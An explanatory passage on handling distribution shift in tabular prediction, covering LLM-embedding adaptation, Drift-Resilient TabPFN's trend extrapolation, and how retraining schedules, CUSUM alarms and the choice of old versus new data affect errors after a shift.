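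Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, took such features from a language model. They turned each row of census data into sentences of the form "The [feature name] is [value]", which the language model converted into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers. They trained a small neural network on the embeddings from one US state. To adapt it to another state, they trained it further on 32 labelled people from there, so the method uses labels even though the title calls it test-time adaptation.

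The methods were compared by counting how often each came first, using only the pairs of states in which the best method beat the second-best by more than one percentage point.

| Outcome | Embeddings, no further training | Embeddings, trained further on 32 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 85% | 86% |
| Change of address | 78% | 86% |
| Public health insurance | 45% | 56% |

These percentages are shares of wins and don't measure the size of the gains. For public health insurance, further training raised performance by an average of 1.2 percentage points over all 2,550 pairs of states, and by 5.4 points on the 500 pairs with the worst shifts. For the left-hand column, Zeng and colleagues still used 32 labelled people from the new state to choose the settings. But in a separate test with 64 labels, using half for further training worked better for two of the three outcomes than using them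 all to choose settings.

Knowledge about the new environment can partly replace labels. On the public health insurance task, adding an embedding of Wikipedia's description of each state's economy raised performance by another 1.4 points on average. The description may act as a proxy for missing causes, like the English-proficiency measure in the income example. However, Zeng and colleagues found that choosing the right description took a lot of work.

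### Extrapolating a trend

If a link changes steadily, a model can also prepare for the change before new labels arrive. Suppose shape is right 75% of the time, while colour's validity starts at 85% and falls by one percentage point a month. Colour averages 79.5% over the first year, so an ordinary predictor trained on that year follows colour. A year after the last training month, colour is right only 62% of the time. A model that extended the trend would have switched to shape by then.

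Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024), in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, trained a network to make this kind of extrapolation. They generated millions of artificial datasets from causal models whose links changed over time, and trained the network to predict each dataset's later cases from its earlier ones. On real data, the network takes the whole training table, with dates, and predicts new cases without updating its weights. On 18 datasets, its accuracy was 74.4%, compared with 68.8% for the strongest other method, and its AUC was 0.832, compared with 0.786.

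That is a large gain for a field in which special methods have rarely beaten ordinary training. Helli and colleagues cite Wild-Time, a benchmark of shifts over time on which none of 13 methods consistently did better than empirical risk minimization (ERM). However, eight of their 18 datasets were synthetic, and the method is meant for small and moderately sized tables. It also needs past data that contain signs of the change. If colour stayed at 85% throughout training and reversed the day after, the method would have no trend to extend.

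### When to retrain, and on which data

Operators can retrain on a schedule or when an alarm signals a change. Suppose 100 labelled cases arrive each day. With monthly retraining, a change goes uncorrected for an average of 15 days, or 1,500 cases. After the reversal of colour, this delay would cause about 1,125 extra errors. CUSUM with a threshold of 6.9 would detect the reversal in about 5 cases, and waiting for another 32 labelled cases before retraining would bring the total to about 28 extra errors.

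When the error rate rises from 15% to 20%, CUSUM's advantage over the monthly schedule is much smaller. The monthly schedule allows 75 extra errors on average. CUSUM needs about 760 cases to raise the alarm, which means 38 extra errors before the operator begins to collect new training data. At this threshold, false alarms could also occur as often as every ten days, and an operator who discarded the old data after each one would lose accuracy even when no shift had occurred. Many operators could reasonably use an alarm for sudden failures and a schedule for slow ones.

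The choice of data matters as much as the timing. If the operator adds new cases to 10,000 old ones and retrains by ERM, the result depends on how many new cases there are:

| New cases added | What the predictor does | Accuracy after the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 1,500 | Follows colour | 10% |
| About 1,600 to 39,000 | Follows shape | 75% |
| More than 40,000 | Predicts the opposite of colour | 90% |

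At 100 cases a day, a predictor that pools old and new cases would take more than a year to learn what can already be learned from 32 recent cases. Training on recent cases alone is much faster, but it discards old data that is still informative about shape. With 32 cases, the estimate of shape's validity would have a standard error of nearly 8 points, compared with 0.4 points from the old data. It is better to keep the old weight on shape and relearn only the weight on colour, but this requires knowing which link has changed.

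Recent outcomes may also reflect decisions that the predictor influenced, as in the asthma example, so a model retrained on them can learn the effects of the predictor's use. The operator should keep a copy of the old model in case the old link returns.
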